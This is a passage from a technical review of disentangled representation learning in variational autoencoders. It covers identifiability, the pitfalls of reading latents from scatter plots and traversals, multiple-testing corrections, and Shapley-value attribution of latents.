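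On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. On Cars3D, a run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. No method was consistently best, although each might have done better at strengths outside the preset range.

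A researcher could train many networks and keep the best, but would need a way to identify it. The reconstruction error, the divergence, the training objective and the estimated total correlation can all be computed without labels, but none was consistently related to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also chose settings by their score on one labelled data set and tested them with a new random seed, on the same data set or a different one. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model, where chance would give about 50%.

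| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Only the top left figure is much better than chance, and it requires labels for the data set in question. This matters for claims about real conditions, because a researcher who trains 50 networks and reports the one in which a latent follows voltage has used the voltage records to select that network, even if the training objective did not include them.

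### Diagonal posteriors favour some axes

VAE latents still line up with factors more often than randomly rotated ones would. Burgess and colleagues trace this to the encoder's diagonal posterior, whose noise is uncorrelated across latents. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius worked out the mechanism.

Their example is a linear decoder that turns two latents, $x$ and $y$, into three outputs: $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. Noise in the latents adds an expected squared error of

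$$(4^2+3^2+5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2+1^2+1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2$$

For informative latents, a fixed divergence roughly fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. The error is then smallest when $x$ has less noise than $y$, at $2\sqrt{50\cdot 3}\,\sigma_x\sigma_y \approx 24.5\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$. A 45-degree rotation changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest possible error to $52.4\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$, more than twice as much.

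They proved that, in a simplified version of the VAE objective, the error is smallest when the latents have perpendicular effects on the output. In the example, turning the axes slightly away from $x$ and $y$ makes the effects perpendicular and lowers the error to $23.2\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$. PCA also produces perpendicular axes. The proof, like the argument of Burgess and colleagues, doesn't cover factors whose effects are equally strong.

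Experiments that remove the diagonal restriction support the explanation. On dSprites, β-VAE's average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12 when Rolínek and colleagues let the noise be correlated, and a plain autoencoder scored 0.09. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* reports that disentanglement on dSprites rose with β for diagonal-covariance posteriors but not for full-covariance ones.

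Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced β-VAE's diagonal posterior with a more flexible one. The DCI score, which is higher when each latent is important for predicting only one factor, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, a set of three-dimensional scenes. They also point to normalizing flows, invertible networks that turn data into independent Gaussians. Flows are under the same pressure towards independence as VAEs, but their latents are usually entangled. This pressure therefore doesn't explain why a VAE's latents align with factors.

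However, the axes that a diagonal posterior favours depend on how the pixels vary, and the real factors may lie along other axes. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* by altering the images while keeping the factors intact. They picked the most and least disentangled β-VAEs from several restarts. Then they trained a network to change every image slightly so that it was easier to rebuild from the entangled latents and harder from the disentangled ones. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size.

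The table shows the mutual information gap, which is high when one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent does.

| Method | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
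| PCL (not a VAE) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The result is clear on Shapes3D, where the VAEs' scores fell sharply on images with targeted changes but not on noisy ones, while PCL, which learns from the order of images in time, did as well as before. The dSprites result is weaker because noise alone also lowered the VAEs' scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the targeted changes did.

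Zietlow and colleagues also proved that a simplified linear VAE has the same axes as PCA. For tabular data, those axes depend on the units of the columns. Recording voltage in millivolts instead of volts multiplies its variance by a million, so the choice of unit can change what the latents encode unless the researcher rescales the columns first.

### Labels and pairs of examples

A small number of labels can identify good models, which the unsupervised measures couldn't do. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled images, or 0.01% of dSprites, were usually enough. DCI and the mutual information gap, computed from those 100 images, ranked the models much as the full tests did. The rankings still agreed well with the full tests when they randomised 10% of the labels or rounded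 each factor to five values. Labelling only two of the factors weakened the agreement somewhat more. Adding the labels to the training objective worked better than using them only to choose a model.

Labels only help if someone already knows which factors to label and can recognise them in the data. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues note that labelling may not be possible when people can't interpret the observations. Researchers often train a VAE on sensor readings because people can't interpret the readings directly.

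Paired examples require less knowledge. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), the training data are pairs of images that share some factors, such as nearby frames of a video, without specifying which factors or how many. The method estimates which latents differ between the two images and forces the rest to be equal. This rules out the rotated latents $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the start of this section, because they both change when two images differ only in size, while $z_2$ stays the same. Not every kind of weak supervision guarantees disentanglement, and Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, developed a theory to determine which kinds do.

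### Auxiliary variables and built-in structure

A model is identifiable if any two versions that fit the data equally well must have the same latents, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. Khemakhem and colleagues obtained a result of this kind for VAEs by letting the prior depend on an extra observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. The latents must be independent given that variable.

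The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose two cameras took the images and we know which camera took each one. Position has variance 1 for both cameras, but size has variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. Among the second camera's images, $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. The rotated pair is no longer independent given the camera, which rules it out. If the cameras differed only in their *average* size and position, the rotated pair would stay uncorrelated within each camera and the ambiguity would remain. Khemakhem and colleagues likewise need more than the means to change to rule out linear mixing of the latents.

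The extra variable fixes the axes, but someone still has to work out what each one represents, such as size. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the real data that a researcher usually can't check directly, such as independence given the extra variable.

*Structural Equation–VAE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's structure to give latent variables their meaning. The method, SE-VAE, is for tables in which researchers already know which columns measure the same thing, such as survey questions about one attitude. Each group of columns has its own latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the group from these and a shared "nuisance" part that captures influences common to all groups. On simulated tables with 4 to 12 true factors, SE-VAE outscored six other VAEs, including FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, and its DCI score passed 0.75 with 30,000 to 50,000 rows.

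Zhang and colleagues credit the architecture more than the penalties. Switching on the total-correlation penalty raised one score by 0.24 with 5,000 rows but by only 0.08 with 50,000, and the divergence penalty made almost no difference. But they didn't test SE-VAE without its column groups, so the evidence for the architecture comes from comparing SE-VAE with other methods, which had no information about the groups. The simulated data also followed the structure that SE-VAE assumes, apart from some deliberate overlap between groups, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when researchers group the columns wrongly.

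### Newer identifiability results

Several results from 2025 and 2026 replace independence with assumptions about how factors affect the data. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the observed variables, for example by which ones they affect. Its results hold even if the factors are correlated, but they recover groups of latents, each of which may contain more than one dimension.

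Simon and colleagues define factors as separate when their effects are perpendicular. They prove that the model is identifiable if the factors are also independent and at most one is Gaussian. This condition excludes the rotation example, which has two Gaussian latents. They then replace independence with the requirements that the factors have limited ranges, that every combination of values can occur, and that the way the factors interact meets a technical condition. In tests on simulated data, all 720 flows fitted about equally well, but only those trained with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects came close to recovering the true factors.

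Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the impossibility result, but it is better read as a way around that result. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues allows any relation between factors and images, whereas the new assumption restricts that relation. The assumption can also fail for ordinary factors. For example, making a white box taller from its base adds white pixels along its top edge, and so does moving the box up. The two effects overlap, so height and vertical position are not separate factors by this definition, although most people would treat them as separate.

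*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes between a model learning nearly the same latents on every training run and those latents matching the true factors. The second requires further assumptions about the data. With those assumptions, applying ICA to the latents of a plain autoencoder gave state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks. A latent that reappears in every run is therefore a stable feature of the method and the data, but it may still be a mixture of true factors.

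### When the real factors are correlated

A penalty on dependence can also push a network away from the right latents, as in the earlier example of dSprites without large shapes on the left. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of body height and foot length. Call them $a$ and $b$, and suppose that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and that they are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.8. Latents equal to $a$ and $b$ would be perfectly disentangled, but their total correlation is 0.51 nats, and FactorVAE with γ = 40 would add a penalty of about 20 nats. The following pair is independent and incurs no such penalty:

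$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{3.6}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{0.4}}$$

One latent is overall body size, and the other is how tall a person is for their feet. Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that if the prior treats latents as independent but the real factors are dependent, a model can match the data distribution exactly only with entangled latents. For a machine whose voltage and temperature rise together, the independent latents might be overall load and the temperature relative to that load. An engineer might find both easy to understand, but neither would match a recorded condition one to one.

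They trained 2,880 models with the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, after correlating one pair of factors in the training data. The table shows how entangled that pair was in the latents, averaged over models.

| Correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
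| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation in all three data sets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. There, even the model with the best DCI score out of 180 had one latent that tracked the two correlated factors rising together and another that tracked departures from that pattern. Träuble and colleagues warn that scores averaged over all factors can hide the entanglement of a single pair.

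Simon and colleagues' theorem allows correlated factors, but it wouldn't cover the strongest correlation here, because some combinations of size and viewing angle never occurred in training. Träuble and colleagues cut the entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17 by using linear regression on 100 labelled images to convert the two mixed latents into estimates of size and angle. Simple regression failed in some other cases, such as when factors had no natural order.

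Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better and often gave perfect DCI scores, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data. A simulator can produce such pairs on demand. With a real machine, an engineer would need to find moments when only the voltage changed.

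## What do scatter plots and latent traversals show?

Most researchers who train a VAE on real measurements rely on plots to interpret its latents, because few have a simulator or pairs of examples that differ in one factor. They plot one latent against a measured variable, plot two latents against each other and colour the points by a condition, or change one latent and decode a row of outputs. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) reports that these rows, called latent traversals, remain widely used. *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* describes the VAE features of heart recordings as interpretable and easy to visualise. These are different properties, because a person can see a change clearly and still misinterpret it.

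### One latent against a measured variable

An early example comes from the Ising model in physics, a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Most spins point the same way below a temperature of about 2.27, in the model's units, and they are disordered above it. In *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, Wetzel (2017) trained a VAE with a single latent on 50,000 simulated grids of 28 × 28 spins, without giving it the temperatures. Wetzel then plotted the latent against each grid's magnetization, the average of its spins, with up counted as 1 and down as −1. The points lay close to a straight line, in three clusters: mostly up, mostly down and disordered. Wetzel concluded that the latent corresponds to the known order parameter, which physicists use to tell the two phases apart.

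The plot is good evidence that the latent encodes magnetization. Magnetization shrinks as temperature rises, so the latent might instead encode temperature, but then it would not separate "up" grids from "down" ones and could not produce a line that runs from −1 to 1. Magnetization is also easy to recover because it is just an average over the input, and PCA recovered it slightly more accurately than the VAE did. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, notes that principal components tend to correspond to order parameters in such systems. Wetzel also knew which quantity to plot, found the number of latents by experiment, and tuned the weight of the divergence to suit the problem.

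Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, also checked which quantities each latent does not depend on. Their network, SciNet, compresses observations into latents with a β-VAE penalty and then answers a question about the observations. For a damped pendulum, the observations were 50 positions and the question was the position at another time. The researchers varied the spring constant between 5 and 10 and the damping factor between 0.5 and 1 in the simulations. They plotted each of the three latents as a surface over both quantities. One latent rose almost linearly with damping and hardly changed with the spring constant, another depended only on the spring constant, and the third was nearly constant.

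Iten and colleagues concluded that SciNet had recovered the parameters physicists use. Even so, the plot doesn't show whether the latent represents the pendulum's spring constant or its frequency, and they describe it as both. With a mass of 1 and weak damping, the frequency is close to the square root of the spring constant. For spring constants between 5 and 10, the constant and its square root have a correlation of 0.999, so a latent that is nearly linear in one is nearly linear in the other. Simulations over a wider range could distinguish the two.

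The SciNet results assume uncorrelated sampling, meaning that the physical parameters vary independently in the training data. In another example, SciNet predicted the positions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth. Each of its two latents held a linear combination of the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, rather than the angle of one planet.

Real measurements are harder to interpret. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* (Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues, 2025) applied a β-VAE with 32 latents to electrocardiograms (ECGs) from 41,927 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. It correlated each latent with eight standard ECG measurements. The table lists some of the strongest correlations and the share of variance that a straight line accounts for in each.

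| Latent | Measurement | Correlation | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | PR interval (delay between atria and ventricles) | 0.76 | 58% |
| 10 | Heart rate | 0.71 | 50% |
| 30 | QT interval (ventricles' electrical cycle) | −0.70 | 49% |
| 25 | QRS duration (spread of the signal through the ventricles) | −0.66 | 44% |
| 31 | T-axis (direction of the recovery signal) | −0.53 | 28% |

Chance can't explain these correlations, because with 41,927 people even a correlation of 0.01 is significant at the 5% level. But each latent could track either the named measurement or something that varies with it. Yeung and colleagues report that latents 10 and 30 both capture variation in heart rate and in the QT interval, which shortens when the heart beats faster. The network received only a median beat, a typical single heartbeat computed from a ten-second recording, and this can leave out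 the heart rate. Latent 10 therefore probably follows changes in the shape of a beat that accompany a faster rate.

This kind of confounding can produce convincing plots. Suppose a latent correlates at 0.9 with a machine's temperature, and temperature correlates at 0.8 with voltage. If the relations are linear and the latent has no other link to voltage, its correlation with voltage is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, about as strong as the best results in the table. Among readings at the same temperature, the latent and voltage would be uncorrelated.

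Yeung and colleagues describe 21 of their 32 latents as disentangled. The other 11 varied very little from person to person and remained correlated with other latents. They also warn that statistical independence did not separate biological functions, since most latents were associated with sets of genes from several functional groups.

### Two latents coloured by a condition

When Wetzel gave the VAE two latents, the second stayed close to zero, and a scatter plot of both separated the phases along the first. In the related XY model, spins can point in any direction in a plane. The scatter plot for this model showed ordered states spread around a central cluster of disordered ones. A state's distance from the centre increased with the strength of its magnetization, but neither latent had a meaning of its own, because rotating the plot leaves its pattern unchanged.

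When the colours in a scatter plot separate cleanly, the two latents *together* carry information about the condition. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) trained a β-VAE with 24 latents on the 3D-Shapes images, which have labelled factors. A plot of latents 16 and 22 showed ten clusters, one for each floor colour. Although this is about as clear as a scatter plot can be, floor colour is encoded across two latents.

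The pattern in a scatter plot also depends on how the points are coloured. A researcher can try twenty conditions and then choose the one that gives the most striking plot. Some plots take the colour from the latents themselves. *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* (David, 2025) plots people's latents and colours each person by their dominant latent, so points from different parts of the latent space would tend to get different colours even if the latents meant nothing. *Self-Supervised Distillation of Legacy Rule-Based Methods for Enhanced EEG-Based Decision-Making* (2025) colours brain-recording events by a classifier's predictions, then sets one latent to zero and replots. If the colours mix more, the paper takes this as evidence that the latent matters to the classifier. That may be right, but the classifier's predictions can differ from the patients' real diagnoses.

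Both of these plots use PCA to reduce many latents to two axes, which causes a further problem. Suppose that ten latents are independent and each has variance 1, as the prior demands. Every direction then has the same variance, so PCA has no reason to prefer one, and its two axes keep only 20% of the total. If five latents have collapsed, their means hardly vary, and two axes keep about 40% of the variance in the means. Two groups that differ greatly in a discarded direction can overlap completely in the plot. The better a VAE matches its prior, the less a PCA plot of its latents can show. (Non-linear methods such as t-SNE mainly preserve which points are neighbours, so the gaps between clusters in their plots say little about real distances.)

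Scatter plots and traversals can also lead to different verdicts on the same models. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) compares three models of galaxy images. β-VAE and IDVAE both looked entangled in the scatter plots, but IDVAE did better than β-VAE in the traversals.

### Latent traversals

To make a traversal, a researcher encodes a real example, changes one latent in steps while holding the others fixed, and decodes the result at each step. Yeung and colleagues varied each latent from −3 to 3 and drew the resulting heartbeats. Because only one latent changes at a time, a traversal shows that latent's effect on the decoder's output, whereas a scatter plot shows only what varies together.

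Leeb and colleagues found a latent that was correlated with a factor it didn't control. In their 3D-Shapes network, latent 4 was correlated with the object's size but mainly influenced its shape. Changing latent 20 affected both size and latent 4, while changing latent 4 didn't affect latent 20. Someone who plotted latent 4 against size might therefore have named it after the wrong factor.

To find such links, they decode a changed set of latents, encode the output again, and see which latents have moved:

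$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|h_k(z^{(j)}) - h_k(z)\big|^2\Big]$$

Here $z^{(j)}$ is $z$ with a new random value for latent $j$, and $h_k$ is the value of latent $k$ after decoding and re-encoding. If $M_{jj}$ is near 0, changing latent $j$ has no effect that the encoder can detect. If it is near 1, the encoder recovers the new value almost exactly. If $M_{jk}$ is large for some $k \neq j$, changing latent $j$ also changes the re-encoded value of latent $k$, so a traversal of latent $j$ changes more than one thing at a time.

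A traversal can also leave the region where real data lie. If two jointly Gaussian latents have a correlation of 0.8 and both equal 2 in the starting example, moving the first to −2 while holding the second at 2 gives a combination about 50 million times less probable. The decoder will still produce an output, but training did little to make outputs for such combinations realistic. When Leeb and colleagues followed a straight line between two real images in latent space, the pictures in the middle had blurry, unrealistic shadows, which did not appear along a curved path that stayed near the data.

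Some common choices make this more likely. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) extends each traversal to 1.5 times the latent's lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images, so its ends usually lie beyond anything in the batch. *Self-Supervised Distillation of Legacy Rule-Based Methods* starts from the average latents of all events that the classifier labeled pathological. If those events are of two distinct types, the average may resemble neither. The first paper also presents only "some of the more meaningful traversals", and the galaxy study shows the six most sensitive latents of ten, for lack of space. Readers can't tell from such a selection how many of the remaining latents had no clear meaning.

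A traversal can look realistic and still omit useful details, because it shows only what the decoder produces. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, trained networks to predict age, sex and five-year mortality from median heartbeats, and trained the same kind of network on a VAE's reconstructions of those heartbeats. With the reconstructions, the average error for age rose from 7.60 to 8.33 years. The AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.93 to 0.90 for sex and from 0.84 to 0.81 for mortality. The VAE had discarded rare and subtle details that helped prediction, although some of what it discarded may have been noise, such as muscle activity.

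Patlatzoglou and colleagues also made traversals of clinical factors. A second network maps an age to typical latents, from which the decoder generates a matching heartbeat. As age increased, the PR interval lengthened and the main peaks shrank, in line with medical knowledge. The researchers warn that age and mortality risk are related, so unrecognised confounding can distort such explanations. A traversal of mortality risk may therefore largely show the effects of ageing.

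A traversal also doesn't show what information the other latents carry. In *Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs*, van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues reserved one of 600 latents for the pumping function of the left ventricle and trained it on doctors' ratings. A cardiologist recognised several known signs of poor function in its traversals. The latent predicted impaired function with an AUC of 0.868, but the other 599 latents reached 0.857, even though a competing network was supposed to remove this information from them. Those latents stay fixed during the traversal, so the pictures show only one of the ways the model represents heart function. The cardiologist's judgement supports the view that the visible signs are medically relevant, but it is one person's reading.

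*Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human viewer with software. Its driving model compresses camera images into 32 latents. The software moves a latent two standard deviations up and down, subtracts one decoded image from the other, selects the tenth of pixels with the highest values, and uses an image-segmentation model to name what they depict, such as road or vehicles. This removes the influence of the viewer's expectations, but the software always selects a tenth of the pixels, so it can assign a meaning to a latent that has almost no effect. It also uses the encoder's noise for that image as the standard deviation, so it tests informative latents with small changes that training has made the decoder insensitive to.

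### Real examples with extreme values

When decoder outputs are unrealistic, researchers can instead look at the real examples for which a latent is highest and lowest. David did this with survey answers from 2,058 people. A language model turned each person's answers into 384 numbers, which a VAE compressed into 64 latents. Latent 33 stood out because it had the largest variance and range. People at its high end gave 62.9 more extreme answers, such as "Strongly agree", and 73.3 fewer neutral answers than people at its low end. David reports p < 0.001 and a large effect, and describes the latent as opinion strength and decisiveness.

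The comparison uses real people but doesn't hold anything else fixed. People at the two ends of the latent may also differ in age, education or patience with long surveys. Some people choose extreme answers out of habit, whatever they think. Since the input came from text, the latent might even reflect little more than how often "strongly" appears in a person's answers.

Comparing only the extremes also exaggerates the strength of a relation. David's effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and it exceeded 0.8. Suppose that a latent and an answer count are jointly Gaussian with correlation r, and that we compare the top and bottom tenths of people. The average latent values in these groups are 1.755 and −1.755, which gives

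$$d = \frac{3.51\,r}{\sqrt{1-0.83\,r^2}}$$

The effect size between the extremes reaches 0.8 at r = 0.22, when the latent accounts for only 5% of the variance in the answer count across everyone. A latent can therefore show a "large" effect between extremes yet predict very little about most people.

David warns that Dimension 33 "should not be interpreted as a predefined or intrinsically privileged feature". Because of the rotation problem, another run could spread the same pattern over several dimensions. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that, in this model, a direction with large variance is associated with how people use answer scales.

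### How many plots pass by chance?

With smaller data sets, a latent can more easily appear related to a condition by chance. Suppose an engineer has 10 latents and 20 recorded conditions for 100 machines, which gives 200 possible plots of a latent against a condition. Even if no latent is related to any condition, about 0.05 × 200 = 10 of the plots will show a statistically significant relationship at the 5% level.

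The correlation needed to pass follows from the usual t-test:

$$r_{\text{min}} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n-2+t^2}}$$

For n = 100 and a two-sided 5% test, the critical t is 1.98 and the correlation threshold is 0.20. If the 200 tests are independent, the strongest chance correlation will be above 0.29 half the time. A correlation of this size looks like a real but noisy trend on a scatter plot, and an engineer who sees only that plot has no reason to doubt it.

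The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The level becomes 0.05/200 = 0.00025, the critical t rises to 3.80 and the correlation threshold rises to 0.36. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it makes real relations harder to find. A true correlation of 0.3 would pass a single test about 86% of the time, but the corrected test only about 26% of the time.

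Scatter plots of pairs of latents make the problem worse because there are more plots to choose from. Ten latents form 45 pairs, and colouring each pair's plot in 20 different ways gives 900 plots. Training 50 networks and keeping the one with the best-looking plot raises the number to 45,000, though a published figure may show only one.

Yeung and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. For 32 latents and a range of diseases, they required p < 0.000087 instead of 0.05. For their genetic analysis, they estimated that the 32 correlated latents amounted to 23 independent tests, and divided the usual genetic threshold by 23. However, such a correction only guards against chance correlations, and the correlation of 0.72 with voltage in the confounded machine would easily pass it.

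### Turning a plot into a test

The engineer can avoid most of the penalty for 200 tests by separating exploration from testing. One set of machines serves to train the VAE, and another to look at as many plots as the engineer likes. Before opening the data from a third set, the engineer writes down a claim, for example that latent 4 rises with voltage among readings at similar temperatures. With 100 machines in the third set, a simple correlation needs to reach only 0.20, because there is now one test. (Holding temperature fixed raises the threshold very slightly.)

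The data have to be split by machine or patient, not by reading. Consecutive readings from one machine resemble each other, so 10,000 readings from ten machines may carry little more information about differences between machines than ten readings would. Van der Valk and colleagues split 33,610 labelled ECGs from 2,736 patients so that each patient's recordings stayed in the same part. A test on patients from another hospital would be stronger. Yeung and colleagues list the lack of such an independent group as a limitation.

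To test all 200 pairs, the engineer can use shuffling to set a threshold suited to the data. The engineer randomly reassigns the records of conditions among the machines, keeping each record's 20 values together, and notes the largest of the 200 correlations. After 1,000 repetitions, the new threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. It allows for related conditions, such as voltage and temperature, which Bonferroni's correction treats as separate chances of error. If each machine has several readings, all the readings from one machine have to be moved together.

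Correlation also misses relations that aren't roughly linear. A latent that is high for both very low and very high voltages may have a correlation of zero with voltage. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, but estimates from small samples are too high. If 100 machines are sorted into ten equal groups by a latent and ten equal groups by voltage, the mutual information estimated from the counts in the 100 combinations will average about 0.5 nats even if the two are unrelated. That is about the true mutual information between two jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8. An estimate is therefore meaningful only alongside the values from shuffled data and an interval that shows how much it varies across samples of machines. Using fewer groups reduces the bias but hides finer patterns.

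These tests cover only one trained network, and "latent 4" may encode something different in the next run. Lang and colleagues propose a greedy alignment method that pairs latents from different runs before combining results. The engineer could train 20 networks, match their latents on the exploration data, and count how many pass the voltage test on the held-out machines. A relation that appears in only three of the 20 probably appeared in the first plot because of a chance choice of random seed.

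The engineer can turn a traversal into a test in a similar way. They first state which sensor readings should change as the latent rises, and in which direction. They then make traversals from many held-out machines and re-encode the outputs to check that the other latents stay the same. If it is safe, the engineer can also raise the voltage on a real machine while keeping its temperature steady, and see whether the latent changes as predicted. That experiment would separate the effect of voltage from that of temperature, which the plots of recorded data could not do if the two always rose together.

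## What do Shapley values, decision trees and other importance measures compute?

An engineer can confirm that a latent follows voltage without knowing whether a fault detector uses that latent. Feature attribution methods address this question by scoring a model's inputs, which may be pixels, sensor readings or latents. Each method defines "contribution" differently.

### The Shapley value

Suppose a classifier reads two latents of a dSprites image, position and size, and outputs the probability that the shape overlaps a marked area on the right. For a large heart on the right, it outputs 0.90. With neither latent known, the expected output is 0.20, the average over all images. Given only the heart's position it is 0.60, and given only its size it is 0.30. How much each latent adds depends on which one comes first:

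| Order | Position adds | Size adds |
|---|---|---|
| Position, then size | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Size, then position | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

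where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, each fraction is ½.

Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies four axioms, which Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, list as follows:

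- Efficiency: the values add up to the output minus the average output (here 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.90 − 0.20).
- Symmetry: two inputs that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley values do not show interactions between latents separately. Position alone adds 0.40 and size alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70, which is 0.20 more than their sum. The extra 0.20 arises only when the heart is both large and on the right, and the formula splits it equally between the two latents.

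The amount of computation the formula requires also grows quickly, because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets. Ten latents have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but the number of subsets of the 4,096 pixels in a dSprites image has more than 1,200 digits. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of approximations that made Shapley values popular for explaining models. One of them, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values by weighted regression on a sample of subsets.

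### Filling in the missing inputs

A classifier can't run with a latent missing, so computing $v(S)$ means filling in the unknown latents and averaging the outputs. There are two common ways to do this:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z_S, Z_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z_S, Z_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, Z_S = z_S\big]$$

Marginal filling takes the unknown latents $Z_{\bar S}$ from randomly chosen images, while conditional filling takes them only from images that share the known values $z_S$. The version of dSprites discussed earlier has no large shapes in the left half. If we know only that a shape is on the left, marginal filling will still sometimes make it large, but conditional filling never will.

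Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and used marginal filling as an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal filling is better. In their example, a model outputs its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second input always equals the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional filling gives 0.25 to each input, even though the model ignores the second, while marginal filling gives all 0.5 to the first.

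Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, object that marginal filling runs the model on implausible combinations of inputs absent from its training data, where its output means little, and note that almost all software computes this version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both marginal and conditional filling, including that conditional filling requires an additional model of how the inputs are related. Marginal filling is the better choice for checking whether a model uses a latent, because it gives zero to any latent the model ignores.

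If the latents are independent, the known ones carry no information about the unknown ones, so both ways of filling in the unknown ones give the same $v(S)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only under independence. This agreement is a technical reason to compute Shapley values on the latents of a disentangled VAE, although the argument needs only independence. The rotated latents $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent, so their Shapley values are just as well defined, but they are much harder to put into words because each latent mixes size and position.

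Real latents are only approximately independent. For a linear model $f = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$ and jointly Gaussian latents with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the value of the first latent is

$$\phi_1^{\text{marg}} = w_1z_1 \qquad \phi_1^{\text{cond}} = w_1z_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(w_2z_1 - w_1z_2)$$

The gap is proportional to the correlation ρ. Suppose the model's output is just $z_1$, and the value of $z_2$ is 1. Conditional filling then gives the unused $z_2$ an attribution of 0.05 if ρ = 0.1 and 0.40 if ρ = 0.8.

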